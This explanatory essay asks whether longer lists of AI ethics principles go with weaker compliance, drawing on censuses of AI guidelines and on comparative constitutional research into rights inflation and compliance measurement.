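# Do Longer Lists of AI Principles Predict Weaker Compliance?

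## What are AI principles, and how did the lists grow?

An AI principle is a short statement of a value or duty that people who make or use artificial intelligence ought to respect. Some are broad (AI systems should be fair), and some are close to instructions (a developer should let outsiders test a powerful model before release). Principles usually come in lists, and companies, governments, international bodies and professional societies have published hundreds of these lists since about 2016. Few are legally binding. As the lists multiplied, critics began to argue that each added principle makes the rest easier to ignore. If they are right, a developer with five principles should, other things equal, follow them better than a developer with twenty-five. The claim concerns principles meant for developers, the companies and researchers who build AI systems. It does not cover the written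 rules that some developers give their models to govern how the models answer.

### Who writes the lists, and for whom

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) conducted the largest census of AI principles documents for years. They found 84, of which 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies wrote 19, government agencies 18, research institutions nine, intergovernmental bodies eight, and non-profits and professional societies seven each. The issuers included Google, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, as well as the Royal College of Physicians, a federation of trade unions and the Greens in the European Parliament. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had its own list in the sample.

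The intended readers were just as mixed. Jobin and colleagues counted 27 documents written for several groups at once and 24 written for the issuer's own staff or members. Another 13 named no audience, and only three were written specifically for developers or designers. So the AI principles a developer came across in 2019 were mostly either promises made by their own management or appeals to everybody. This difference matters for any study of compliance, because a company that disregards somebody else's advice has not broken a promise of its own.

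The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), a public database set up by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, makes a similar distinction. Its editors use "binding agreement" only for documents whose issuer can sanction a breach. A "voluntary commitment" is a clear promise with no stated consequence for breaking it, and a "recommendation" is a request for others to act. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only a fraction of the 160-odd guidelines then in the inventory had enforcement mechanisms. *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*, a notice from CEPIS, a federation of European computing societies, gives the number as ten.

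The lists overlap heavily, though no principle appears in all 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read. Transparency appears in 73, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appears in 14 and solidarity in six.

The agreement is partly just in the wording, though. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) compares how different documents define the same principle. In a paper from the Internet Society, fairness means that AI "provides socio-economic opportunities for all", while in a New Zealand list it means that AI systems "do not unjustly harm". A developer could satisfy the New Zealand definition by doing nothing, but would hardly satisfy the Internet Society's that way. A count of principles is therefore a count of labels, and two lists with the same labels may set quite different requirements.

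### More documents

Published counts of sets of AI principles rose steeply. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* gathered 27 sets at the end of 2018. Jobin and colleagues found 84 within months, AlgorithmWatch listed more than 160 by April 2020 and eventually 173, and Corrêa and colleagues analysed 200.

Each team searched differently, and some kept their samples small on purpose, so these figures should not be read as a time series. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), for example, covered 36 documents when far more were available. Corrêa and colleagues reached 200 by merging two existing collections, removing duplicates and then searching the web in five languages. Of those 200 documents, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Most of the rise from 84 to 200 therefore comes from better searching. The burst of production was short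 and had probably peaked before most of the reviews that measured it came out.

Growth since then is harder to measure. AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions in April 2024 because it lacked funding. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, an article from January 2026, puts the number of guidelines in the "hundreds" and adds that production has slowed, but it relies for the slowdown on Corrêa and colleagues, who reviewed documents mostly from before 2023. No newer census of the principles themselves seems to exist.

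The newest large counts cover AI policy in general, not just lists of principles. The policy database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, covers more than 1,300 AI initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) draws on a corpus of 1,260 policy instruments. Laws and national programmes make up much of both collections, so comparing 1,300 with 200 does not show that lists of principles have multiplied sixfold. The collections do show that governments are working on many kinds of AI policy, though proposals far outnumber laws. The paper's corpus includes a scan of 82,967 bills in the US Congress, from the 114th to the 119th; 558 had titles about AI, and 14 of those became law.

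### Longer lists?

The critics' argument is usually about list length (the number of separate principles, rights or commitments in a single document), not the number of documents. There is surprisingly little evidence that lists have grown longer.

The counts in reviews can mislead about how long the lists are. Jobin and colleagues sorted what they read into 11 principles, Corrêa and colleagues into 17, and Fjeld and colleagues into 47, which they grouped under eight themes. These categories are the reviewers' own, and a review that uses finer ones will count more principles, whatever the length of the documents.

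A better measure is how many principles the average document contains. The mentions in Jobin and colleagues' table add up to 444 across 84 documents, or 5.3 principles per document. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) examined 100 sets of principles from sources published between 2016 and 2022. They found 521 mentions of principle keywords, or 5.2 per set, with a range from two to 15. The two teams coded differently, so the near match is partly luck. But Tidjon and Khomh used 33 keywords where Jobin and colleagues used 11 categories, which should have raised the later average, so these figures don't suggest that lists got longer.

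Six of the best-known lists tell much the same story when one goes by their own numbering.

| List | Year | Meant mainly for | Numbered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (Future of Life Institute, a non-profit) | 2017 | AI researchers and developers | 23 |
| OECD Recommendation on AI | 2019 | Governments and everyone active in AI | 5 principles, plus 5 recommendations to governments |
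| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | Member states | 10 principles |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | 2023 | Organisations developing advanced AI | 11 |
| White House voluntary commitments | 2023 | Leading AI companies | 8 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 2024 | Leading AI companies | 8 |

The oldest list is the longest. Over these seven years, the intended audience narrowed from the world at large to the few companies building the most capable systems, and the items became more like tasks that somebody could check. The White House and Seoul lists are also voluntary commitments in the strict sense, meaning companies' public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own.

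Even these numbers depend on what counts as a principle. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* also describes the UNESCO document as a list of ten principles, but the document has separate sections of values and policy actions that a stricter reader might add. The OECD list has five items, or ten if the recommendations to governments count. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) coded 21 prominent guidelines against a common set of issues, and the 23 Asilomar principles came to only 12 distinct aspects because several of the principles deal with the same matter.

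Individual lists sometimes grow. Hagendorff counts 14 aspects in the 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the guidance published by the engineers' association IEEE, and 18 in the first full edition of 2019. Lee (2026), in *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, proposes expanding South Korea's ten national principles to 14, but also observes that too many overlapping and conflicting rules have made principles hard to apply. The January 2026 article on AI guidelines proposes adding animals. In the other direction, *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) records that Floridi and colleagues condensed 47 principles from six documents into five in 2018.

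A developer can make promises in several documents, so the length of each document may be the wrong thing to measure. Google published its own principles in 2018, belongs to the Partnership on AI, an industry association with a list of its own, and later signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. None of those lists is especially long. Corrêa and colleagues found five separate documents from IBM and four from Microsoft. If principles do crowd one another out, this could happen across all of a company's documents even when each list is short.

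### Scope and detail

A text can grow by covering more topics or by saying more about each. *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement* (Ginsburg, 2010) separates the two in a study of national constitutions, calling the range of topics scope and the amount laid down about each one detail. Ginsburg measured scope as the share of 49 topics on which a constitution has a substantive provision, and used word count as a rough proxy for detail. Japan's 1946 constitution covers a broad range of topics briefly, while Thailand's 1997 constitution covers a broad range in great detail, even specifying the committees that were to select the members of each watchdog agency. Because drafters have limited time, Ginsburg expects them to give each topic less care as they cover more topics.

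AI lists differ in the same two ways. In Hagendorff's table, Microsoft's principles cover six aspects in 75 words, while IBM's cover six in 4,488 words, about sixty times as many. Microsoft's count is slightly generous, because Hagendorff normally credited an issue only if the text gave it a paragraph of discussion, but waived this rule for texts made up entirely of brief mentions. The yearly reports of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, more than doubled in word count between 2016 and 2018, while the number of aspects fell from 13 to 12. Word count is therefore a poor proxy for list length. The two may even have opposite effects on compliance, since a page of explanation leaves less room to argue about whether somebody has broken a principle.

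### The constitutional parallel

Constitutions also contain lists of promises, often with no obvious means of enforcement, and unlike AI lists, they have visibly grown longer. *How many rights is enough?* (Elkins and Ginsburg, 2021) identifies 116 different rights that have appeared in national constitutions since 1789. The median constitution had slightly fewer than 20 of them in 1900 and has more than 40 today. Brunei's has two and Bolivia's has 88. Because constitutions vary so much and there are decades of records on how governments treat people, researchers can examine whether countries that promise more deliver less.

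To answer the question, we need to distinguish de jure rights, which a text promises, from de facto rights, which people have in practice. Elkins and Ginsburg give the example of North Korea, whose constitution guarantees freedom of religion while the state imprisons pastors. Ginsburg's example of the reverse is Australia, which protects rights strongly but has no bill of rights in its constitution. In AI, a company's published pledge to let outside experts test its models before release is a de jure commitment. Whether the company keeps it de facto depends on whether the experts get access, and early enough to change anything.

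Two further terms describe what might close the gap. A promise is justiciable if someone entitled to sue can have a court enforce it. A bank's statement that its lending algorithm will be fair is normally not justiciable, so a rejected applicant would need another basis for suing, such as a law against discrimination in lending. An independent enforcer is a body that can investigate or sanction those it oversees and is not controlled by them. A data protection authority that can inspect a developer's records and fine the developer qualifies. An ethics board whose members the company appoints and can dismiss does not, although AlgorithmWatch would count a company's guidelines as binding if such a board could at least question the company's decisions.

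The critics' argument, dilution, is that each added principle weakens the enforcement of the others. One rival explanation is selection, in which those least able or willing to comply write the longest lists, so long lists and weak compliance go together without one causing the other. Another is that length has no effect and compliance depends on other things. No large study seems to have tested these explanations on AI lists, where the closest evidence is the companies' record on the White House and Seoul commitments. Chilton and Versteeg examined the question using the world's constitutions in a 2025 study.

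## How can compliance be compared between a short list and a long one?

Suppose one AI developer makes five promises and keeps four of them, while another makes 25 and keeps 15. The second developer has kept more promises (15 against four) and broken more (ten against one). Its compliance share, the fraction of its own promises that it keeps, is lower, at 60% against 80%. These numbers cover only what each developer promised. If the first developer never mentioned outside testing and lets nobody test its models, its numbers stay the same. A measure of the level of protection would reflect the lack of testing, because it scores every developer on the same set of behaviours, whatever they promised.

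The four possible measures give different answers about which developer did better, and three of them are also affected by the length of the list itself. Adding a promise can raise the number kept or the number broken but can't lower either, so counting kept promises favours long lists and counting broken promises favours short ones. The share of promises kept can rise or fall as a list grows, but if every promise so far has been kept, a new one can't raise the share and may lower it. Researchers who compare constitutions have had to choose among these measures, and their choice partly determines whether long constitutions look bad.

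### Scoring a state on its own promises

The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg produced the first dataset of this kind for *Sham Constitutions* (2013). They read 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010, and checked each one for 15 rights in three groups:

- **Personal integrity:** bans on arbitrary arrest, torture and the death penalty, the right to a fair trial, and habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention).
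- **Civil and political freedoms:** assembly or association, movement, religion, the vote, and press or expression.
- **Socioeconomic and group rights:** health, education, equality of the sexes in marriage and at work, and protection of minorities.

For each right that the constitution promises, the state earns up to one point, depending on how well it respects that right in practice. The score is then

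compliance score = points earned on promised rights ÷ points possible on promised rights

A state that promises ten of the 15 rights earns six points out of ten, or 0.6, if it fully respects four of them, half respects four and ignores two. Its treatment of the other five rights doesn't affect the score.

The weak part of Law and Versteeg's comparison was its data on practice. Most came from CIRI, a dataset that rates governments' respect for various rights from 1981 to 2010, and they had to fill the gaps from four other sources. For health and education they used World Bank figures on life expectancy and literacy, so they had to decide how long people must live before a state counts as keeping a promise of health. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, call these figures a rather crude proxy for rights.

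Law summarised the results in a blog post, I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012). Sudan had the worst sham constitution, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst 25, although its record on personal integrity was especially poor and a law lecturer in Kampala had just dismissed its constitution as "an illusory law". Law explains that the lowest scores go to countries that promise a wide range of rights and fail to uphold them, while countries that promise little "don't do too badly, regardless of how they actually behave".

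That last remark is true of a count of broken promises, since a state with two promises can break at most two. It isn't quite true of the ratio, because a state that promises one right and violates it earns zero points out of one, the lowest possible score. But a state loses no points for leaving a right out. A dictatorship can leave out every right it intends to violate, promise only freedom of movement, keep that promise and score a perfect 1. If it promises none of the 15, it has no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

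Compliance ratios also vary more by chance when lists are short. Suppose every state keeps each promise with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A state with four promises then has an 18% chance of keeping half of them or fewer, while a state with 14 has about a 1% chance. States with few promises will therefore cluster at both the top and the bottom of a ranking, even though all the states are equally reliable.

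### Half a point for silence

Gutmann and colleagues built their database partly to get round the patchy data. It covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 and takes all its information on constitutional texts from one project and all its information on practice from another, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which collects ratings from more than 3,500 country experts. The two projects overlap consistently on 14 rules:

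- **Property rights and the rule of law:** private property, judicial independence, equality before the law, and the rule of law itself.
- **Political rights:** association, assembly, and forming parties.
- **Civil rights:** free media, free speech, free movement, and religious freedom.
- **Basic human rights:** life, freedom from slavery, and protection from torture.

A rule promised in the constitution scores 1 if the government keeps it and 0 if it doesn't. Any other rule scores 0.5, however the government behaves, because every country starts at 0.5 and can move up or down only by making a commitment.

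V-Dem's experts typically rate practice on a five-point scale, and Gutmann and colleagues count the top two categories as compliance and the rest as noncompliance. A government that generally allows peaceful assemblies but in rare cases arbitrarily forbids one therefore counts as having kept its promise. Two conventions make it easier for a government to count as having made a promise than as having kept it. A single relevant clause in the constitution is enough to establish the promise, but when several ratings bear on one rule, the government has to reach the top two categories on all of them.

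Two imaginary countries illustrate the effect of the half point under a simple average of the 14 scores. Country A promises four of the rules and keeps all four. It earns four points for those and half a point each for the ten rules it never mentions, which makes 9/14, or 0.64. Country B promises all 14 and keeps nine, so it also scores 9/14.

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises made | 4 | 14 |
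| Promises kept | 4 | 9 |
| Promises broken | 0 | 5 |
| Compliance share | 100% | 64% |
| Simple average, with 0.5 for silence | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Rules respected in practice, promised or not | 4 to 14 | 9 |

A has a much higher compliance share, B keeps five more promises, and their averages are equal. The bottom row gives a range for A because the other numbers don't cover the ten rules that its constitution leaves out.

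The tie is easy to explain with a little algebra. If a state keeps *k* promises and breaks *b*, its simple average over 14 rules is

1/2 + (*k* − *b*)/28

The average therefore depends only on the number of kept promises minus the number of broken ones, which is four for both countries. Each new promise adds 1/28 if the state keeps it and subtracts 1/28 if the state breaks it, so a new promise raises the expected average only if the state is more likely to keep it than break it.

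The compliance share has a different threshold. A new promise raises the expected share only if the state's chance of keeping it is higher than its current share. If B added a fifteenth promise with a 60% chance of keeping it, its expected share would fall slightly, because 60% is below its current 64%, but the expected gap between kept and broken promises would widen in B's favour.

Silence could be given a value other than 0.5. If it earned zero, the average would count only kept promises, and A would drop to 0.29. If it earned a full point, only broken promises would lower the average, and A would rise to 1. B would stay at 0.64 in both cases because it is silent on nothing. The half point is a reasonable compromise between penalizing silence and rewarding it, but the ranking of a state with few promises depends heavily on the value chosen.

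For their overall index, Gutmann and colleagues run a factor analysis within each of the four areas rather than taking a simple average. This statistical method finds a common pattern in several indicators and gives more weight to the indicators that fit it best. They then average the four area scores and rescale the result so that, over all countries and years, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Two countries like A and B would tie on this index only by chance, because the result depends on which promises each one keeps. A rule's weight also depends on how many rules are in its area. Even if the rules within each area had equal weights, protection from torture, in a group of three, would make up a twelfth of the total, while free speech, in a group of four, would make up a sixteenth.

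Even with weighting, a new promise raises a state's expected score only if the state is more likely to keep it than break it. This holds for any rule with a positive weight, because making no promise still scores halfway between keeping a promise and breaking one. Scores on the published index run from −1.86 to 1.97. If those are close to the scores for breaking everything and keeping everything, a state that promised none of the 14 rules would score about 0.05, almost exactly the world average.

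The database includes a second index that ignores unpromised rules, as Law and Versteeg did. The two indexes correlate at 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most constitutions contain enough of the rules (9.3 on average) that the treatment of unpromised ones has little effect on their scores. But it can greatly change the scores of constitutions with few promises, which are the short lists in any comparison with long ones.

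### Perfect records and falling shares

People often judge a list of promises by asking whether its author kept all of them. This is a poor test for comparing lists of different lengths. Suppose each promise has a 95% chance of being honoured, independently of the rest. The chance of a perfect record is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for every promise:

- with 8 promises, 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66
- with 40 promises, 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

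These are roughly the lengths of the White House commitments and the median constitution. The longer list fails the test 87% of the time and the shorter one 34% of the time, even though there is no dilution, since every promise on both lists is equally likely to be kept. To match the shorter list's chance of a perfect record, each promise on the longer list would need a probability of about 0.99 of being kept.

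Independence is a strong assumption, since real failures tend to happen together. A military government that suspends the constitution, for example, breaks many promises in one day. If all the promises were kept or broken together, both lists would have a 95% chance of a perfect record, and length would make no difference. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, so a longer list still has a lower chance of a perfect record, but the difference is smaller than it would be if failures were independent.

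The compliance share avoids this problem, since the expected share is 95% for both lists, but it can fall even when the original promises haven't been diluted. Suppose Country B started with the same four promises as Country A, kept them all, and later added the other ten. It now keeps nine of the 14, so its share has fallen from 100% to 64%. If those nine are the original four and five of the new ones, B keeps its older promises as well as before, and the share fell because the additions were harder to keep. If they are one of the original four and eight of the new ones, B's compliance with its older promises has weakened.

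A single compliance rate for the whole list mixes older promises with new ones. To test whether adding promises weakens compliance, a study should compare how well the older promises were kept before and after the addition.

### Measuring protection directly

V-Dem avoids counting promises by having people who know the country rate, on a five-point scale, how far members of the executive respect the constitution. In principle the rating covers every promise in the text, but Gutmann and colleagues object that nobody knows which promises the experts have in mind or what they count as a violation. An expert judging Bolivia might consider all 88 rights in its constitution or only the few that are in the news, which makes the ratings hard to use in a study of list length. Some of the ratings also cover years before the country was independent and had a national constitution, such as Afghanistan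 before 1919, and present-day China is rated above the United States.

The other way is to measure how governments treat people, regardless of what their constitutions say. This includes cases that a compliance share leaves out, where governments respect rights that their constitutions never promised. *Constitutional Overperformance* (Metelska-Szaniawska and Lewczuk, 2019) found that such cases are common around the world. If Country A is one of them, it may respect more of the 14 rules than Country B does, despite its short list.

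Subtracting a state's total score for practice from its total for promises can hide broken promises, because rights it respects without having promised to can cancel them out. Metelska-Szaniawska used this measure in a 2021 study of seven rights in post-socialist countries. A state that bans torture on paper but practises it, and leaves the press free without having promised to, has a gap of zero across those two rights. For this reason, Gutmann and colleagues, including Metelska-Szaniawska, later chose not to use the measure to study compliance.

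The Human Rights Score is the most useful measure of protection for studying list length. It estimates how well each state respected human rights in each year, in standard deviations from an average of 0. Our World in Data's *Physical integrity rights score, 1946 to 2019* lists the abuses it covers: government killings, torture, political imprisonment, extrajudicial executions, mass killings and disappearances. A large positive score means that these abuses are rare compared with other countries and years.

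Nobody can observe a state's respect for human rights directly, so the score combines 16 imperfect sources, which Fariss describes in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*. Nine are ratings that researchers derive from the reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department. Four of these cover torture, political imprisonment, killings and disappearances, one each. Two others rate only torture, and three rate political terror in general. The remaining seven record events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions, mostly from historical accounts and news reports.

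The statistical model treats each source a little like a question in an exam, and the state's underlying respect for rights like a student's ability. For a source with only two possible results, the probability of the better one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βθ))

Here θ is the state's underlying level, α sets how easy it is to get the better result, and β sets how sharply the source separates good states from bad ones. With α = −2 and β = 1, a state at θ = 2 has an even chance of the better result, and a state half a unit higher has a 62% chance. With α = −18 and β = 9, the chance is still even at θ = 2 but rises to 99% half a unit higher, so the result indicates the state's level much more precisely. Sources with several grades have a series of cut-off points instead of a single α. The model estimates these values jointly with every state's level in every year, using the combination that best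 fits all the sources.

Fariss adds the contested assumption that monitors may have become stricter over the decades, so a government that received a middling grade in 1980 would receive a worse one for the same conduct today. The model therefore lets the cut-off points for most of the report-based ratings shift from year to year, and holds those for the event records constant. With this adjustment, the estimates of human rights practices improve over time. The political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov dispute the improvement and argue that the model puts heavy weight on rare atrocities such as genocide. Fariss replies that the model treats the event records the same way with and without the adjustment, so extra weight on them can't explain the difference between the two sets of results.

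The dispute matters somewhat for list length because constitutions were growing longer over the same decades. If the score rises too steeply over time, long modern constitutions will look better than they should compared with short old ones. Comparing countries in the same year removes most of this error because it affects them all.

A more serious limit is that the score covers few of the things constitutions promise. It closely matches only two of the 14 rules in the compliance database, the right to life and protection from torture. It doesn't directly measure religious freedom, voting, health or schooling. Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli use a broader dataset, CIRIGHTS, which also covers workers' rights, and they find that the rights to form a trade union and bargain collectively are among the least protected in the world. Torture is also common, but protections from extrajudicial killing,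 political imprisonment and disappearance, which they group with torture, are among the strongest.

In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) examine whether adding rights lowers the level of protection, rather than the share of listed rights a government complies with. This avoids the arithmetic that counts against long lists. But when protection is measured by the Human Rights Score, a government could add thirty rights to its constitution, stop tolerating trade unions and keep the same score, provided it didn't jail, torture or kill the organisers.

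## Do countries that promise more rights protect them less?

Countries that promise more rights do protect them less, on average. Chilton and Versteeg found that countries with more rights in their constitutions have lower Human Rights Scores, and that countries adopting very long lists later did worse than countries adopting shorter ones. It is much less certain that the length of the lists caused these differences. They know of no large-scale variation in the number of rights that comes from outside a country's own politics and could stand in for an experiment. They therefore relied on four weaker kinds of evidence: a comparison of countries, a before-and-after study of 96 new constitutions, a case study of Russia and a survey in Chile.

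Their September 2025 manuscript doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or received a published reply. Versteeg has since written a survey of empirical research on constitutions. In it, according to I•CON's *ICON Volume 24, Issue 1* (2026), she stresses that the field's findings are provisional and probabilistic.

### What counts as a right

Chilton and Versteeg took 102 of the rights recorded by the Comparative Constitutions Project, which Elkins and Ginsburg direct, and counted how many each constitution contains. This measures list length, but unevenly. Seventeen of the 102 items concern equality. One is a general guarantee, and the other 16 name particular grounds such as race, language, age and parentage, so a single sentence that bans discrimination on ten of those grounds adds ten rights. Patents, copyrights, trademarks and intellectual property in general also count separately.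 Another item covers "protections or restrictions related to libel", so even a clause that limits free speech can add a right to the total.

Elkins and Ginsburg observe that older constitutions promised equality in broad terms, while constitutions now increasingly name the groups entitled to it. Some of the increase in the number of listed rights therefore comes from more detailed wording rather than broader promises.

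By this count, the median constitution had 24 rights in 1946 and 44 in 2018. The longest lists are concentrated in Central America, South America and Eastern Europe. Many of the shortest are in countries with long-established common-law systems, such as Australia and the United States.

### The pattern across countries

The full dataset has 10,094 country-years (one country in one year). It covers 55 countries in 1946, 189 in 2018 and 198 altogether. In 2018, each additional right went with a Human Rights Score about 0.013 lower. Over the whole period the figure is 0.011, after Chilton and Versteeg control for four things:

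- **GDP per capita**, because richer countries tend to have better records.
- **Population**, because large countries tend to have worse ones.
- **The Polity score**, a rating of how democratic a country's government is.
- **The year**, so that the comparison is between countries at the same date.

The last control matters a great deal because the median Human Rights Score rose from 0.01 to 0.95 between 1946 and 2018, while the median constitution gained 20 rights. A chart of world medians would therefore show constitutional rights and their protection increasing together. The negative relationship appears in comparisons between countries in the same year.

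A difference of 0.011 per right adds up over a long list. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of list length, an increase of about 48 rights, is associated with a fall in the score from 0.39 to −0.14. Chilton and Versteeg call this a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. It is less than a quarter of the 2.38-point gap in the 2018 Human Rights Score between a country with a fairly bad record (25th percentile) and one with a fairly good record (75th percentile).

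List length is also a poor guide to any particular country's record. On its own, it accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores in 2018. The worst records are concentrated in East Africa, the Middle East and Asia, which are not the regions with the longest lists. Elkins and Ginsburg note that Middle Eastern constitutions tend to contain few rights. They also find that democracies list more rights on average than non-democracies.

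The estimate depends heavily on which countries are in the sample. The main regressions leave out countries with missing data on the controls, which reduces the 2018 sample from 189 countries to 161. With all 189 countries and no controls, the score falls by 0.024 per right, almost twice as much as in the smaller sample. Many of the 28 missing countries are probably very small states, which Polity doesn't rate. To their credit, Chilton and Versteeg chose the sample that gives the smaller estimate, but an estimate this sensitive to the sample isn't a precise measure of what one more right does.

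They also ran the comparison separately for each of the 73 years. The estimate is negative in every year, but it is consistently significant only from about 1980. They suggest that the change could reflect the arrival of newly independent countries, the growing number of sources behind the score, or a real change in how constitutions work. Most constitutions change little from one year to the next, so each year's comparison largely repeats the one before, and the 73 results are weaker evidence than 73 independent results would be.

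### Does the type of right matter?

Critics of long lists often have particular rights in mind, usually the newer ones. Chilton and Versteeg sorted their 102 rights into five types and repeated the analysis for each. One type, which they call third-generation rights, contains collective and environmental rights along with other new or unusual ones, such as consumer rights and the right to bear arms.

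The third column below gives their estimates with all the controls. The last column is a simple benchmark that shows what each estimate would be if every right, whatever its type, went with a fall of 0.011 and all five types grew in proportion as lists got longer.

| Type of right | Rights in the type | Change in score per right | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and political | 43 | −0.018 | −0.026 |
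| Social | 20 | −0.031 | −0.056 |
| Third-generation and other | 12 | −0.104 | −0.094 |
| Economic | 10 | −0.086 | −0.112 |
| Equality | 17 | −0.020 (not significant) | −0.066 |

The estimated harm per right is almost six times as large for third-generation rights as for civil or political rights, but the benchmark shows why this difference can't be attributed to third-generation rights alone. A constitution with one more third-generation right typically has several more rights of other kinds too, so the estimate for this small category reflects all of them. Chilton and Versteeg also warn that the results can't separate the types, because countries with many rights of one type tend to have many of the others.

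Equality is the exception, with an estimate less than a third of the benchmark. Equality clauses are the easiest way to lengthen a list, because each additional ground takes only a word or two. This suggests that naming more groups within an existing promise may be less of a problem than adding new kinds of promise, although the estimate is too imprecise to show whether this is true.

### Before and after a new constitution

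Countries with long lists differ from those with short ones in many ways that the controls leave out, including legal tradition and history of civil war. An event study avoids some of this problem by comparing each country with its own past. Chilton and Versteeg tracked the Human Rights Scores of countries that adopted a new constitution, from five years before adoption to ten years after.

They kept only events with complete data for those years, so the constitutions date from 1951 to 2008. They also dropped any country that adopted another constitution within the same window. The remaining 96 events range from Israel's first basic law of 1958, which contains no rights, to Ecuador's 2008 constitution, which contains 84. These rules exclude most constitutions written at independence and those of countries that replace their constitutions every few years. Promises may be weakest in these countries,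 so the results apply mainly to established states with fairly durable constitutions.

Chilton and Versteeg then divided the events by list length. The long group has 23 constitutions with 55 or more rights, and the comparison group has 73 with 54 or fewer. The estimate is a difference between two changes:

effect = (change in score after a long list) − (change in score after a shorter list)

The estimate is −0.301, which doesn't necessarily mean that protection fell in the countries with long lists. If scores rose by 0.4 in countries that adopted shorter constitutions and by 0.1 in those that adopted long ones, the estimate would be −0.3 even though both groups improved. Scores were rising in much of the world, so some of the gap may be slower progress rather than decline.

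The calculation is informative about list length only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. Nobody can observe that directly, but one can check whether the groups were already diverging before adoption. Chilton and Versteeg tested all the pre-adoption differences together and got a p-value of 0.94, so differences at least this large would be very common if the earlier trends were identical. They found no sign that countries already on a worse course had chosen longer lists.

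This is useful evidence against the simplest version of selection, but with 23 long constitutions, the test could miss a moderate difference in trends. It also can't detect the effects of events at the time of adoption. Countries usually replace their constitutions after a major event such as a revolution, a peace deal or the fall of a dictator, and the same event may lead to both a long list of rights and years of violence. The two groups could therefore look alike for the five years before adoption and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the number of rights.

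### Does the result depend on where the line falls?

Chilton and Versteeg concede that their 75th-percentile cut-off was arbitrary, so they repeated the analysis with every cut-off from the 50th percentile to the 90th, 41 in all. The estimate is negative every time, but it is statistically significant only when the long group starts above roughly the 65th percentile, a threshold somewhere between 39 and 54 rights. They used 90% confidence intervals, a looser standard than the customary 95%.

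The weak results at lower cut-offs are a little surprising. If every right did the same small amount of harm, splitting the constitutions at the median should reveal the effect about as well as separating the top quarter from the rest. If list lengths roughly follow a bell curve, the groups would differ by about 26 rights on average with a median split and 28 with a top-quarter split. The median split also makes the groups equal in size, which should make an effect easier to detect. Either the harm begins only when lists become very long, or a few countries with very long lists produce most of the result.

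If the damage begins only at that length, the finding has little direct bearing on AI principles. The shortest quarter of these constitutions contain up to 32 rights each, while the longest of the well-known AI lists, the Asilomar principles, has 23 items. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, though, because a principle such as fairness is broader than a typical constitutional right.

Chilton and Versteeg ran three other checks on their choice of events. In 11 of the 96 events, the new constitution had fewer rights than the old one, and in another six the number stayed the same. Leaving these out made little difference. Short constitutions also tend to be earlier than long ones, so the study might be comparing decades instead of list lengths. When they dropped all events before 1980, and then all events before 1990, the countries with long lists still did worse both times.

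These checks all keep the same definition of a long list, which is based on the total number of rights rather than the number added. A country that goes from 50 rights to 56 is therefore in the long group, while one that goes from ten to 50 is in the comparison group despite adding 40 rights. Dilution is a claim about adding promises, so grouping the events by the number of rights added would test it more directly.

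### How much can 23 constitutions show?

The evidence probably amounts to fewer than 23 independent cases. Long lists are concentrated in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and most date from the later part of the period. Countries in the same region often go through the same upheavals at the same time. If several post-communist states adopted long lists in the early 1990s and then suffered economic collapse and armed conflict, they are closer to one case than to several. Restricting the sample to events after 1990 accounts for differences between decades, but not for differences between regions within a decade.

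The Human Rights Score is also narrow, covering abuses such as torture and killing, while most of the 102 rights concern other things. Our World in Data publishes a version of the same dataset under a more accurate name, the *Physical Integrity Rights Score*. The narrow focus suits one form of the critics' argument, the fear that new rights will weaken the most basic ones, because protection from torture is among the most basic.

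But Chilton and Versteeg also conclude that longer lists go with a worse overall record of human rights protection, and the Human Rights Score is too narrow to support that claim. If a country added rights to health care and education and then built clinics and schools, but its police became slightly more violent, its score would fall and the clinics and schools wouldn't count. The University of Rhode Island (2023) grades all countries on 25 rights, and repeating the event study with a measure that broad would show whether the added rights brought gains that the score doesn't measure.

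The idea of rights inflation also has a conceptual problem. Before Chilton and Versteeg's study, Theilen argued in *The inflation of human rights* that the objection is formally empty because it has no criteria for deciding which rights are too many. The study supplies a number, 55, but this is only where the top quarter of one sample begins, and it gives a drafter no reason to cut the right to strike rather than the right to a speedy trial.

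### Russia after 1993

Chilton and Versteeg chose Russia to show how a long list might do harm. Its 1993 constitution is in the top quarter by number of rights. The country's average Human Rights Score fell from about −1.20 in the five years before adoption to about −1.80 in the ten years after. In 2017, one of them conducted around 40 interviews in Moscow and Kazan with academics, activists, a judge and members of religious groups. The case study describes how officials justified restrictions on some rights by appealing to others.

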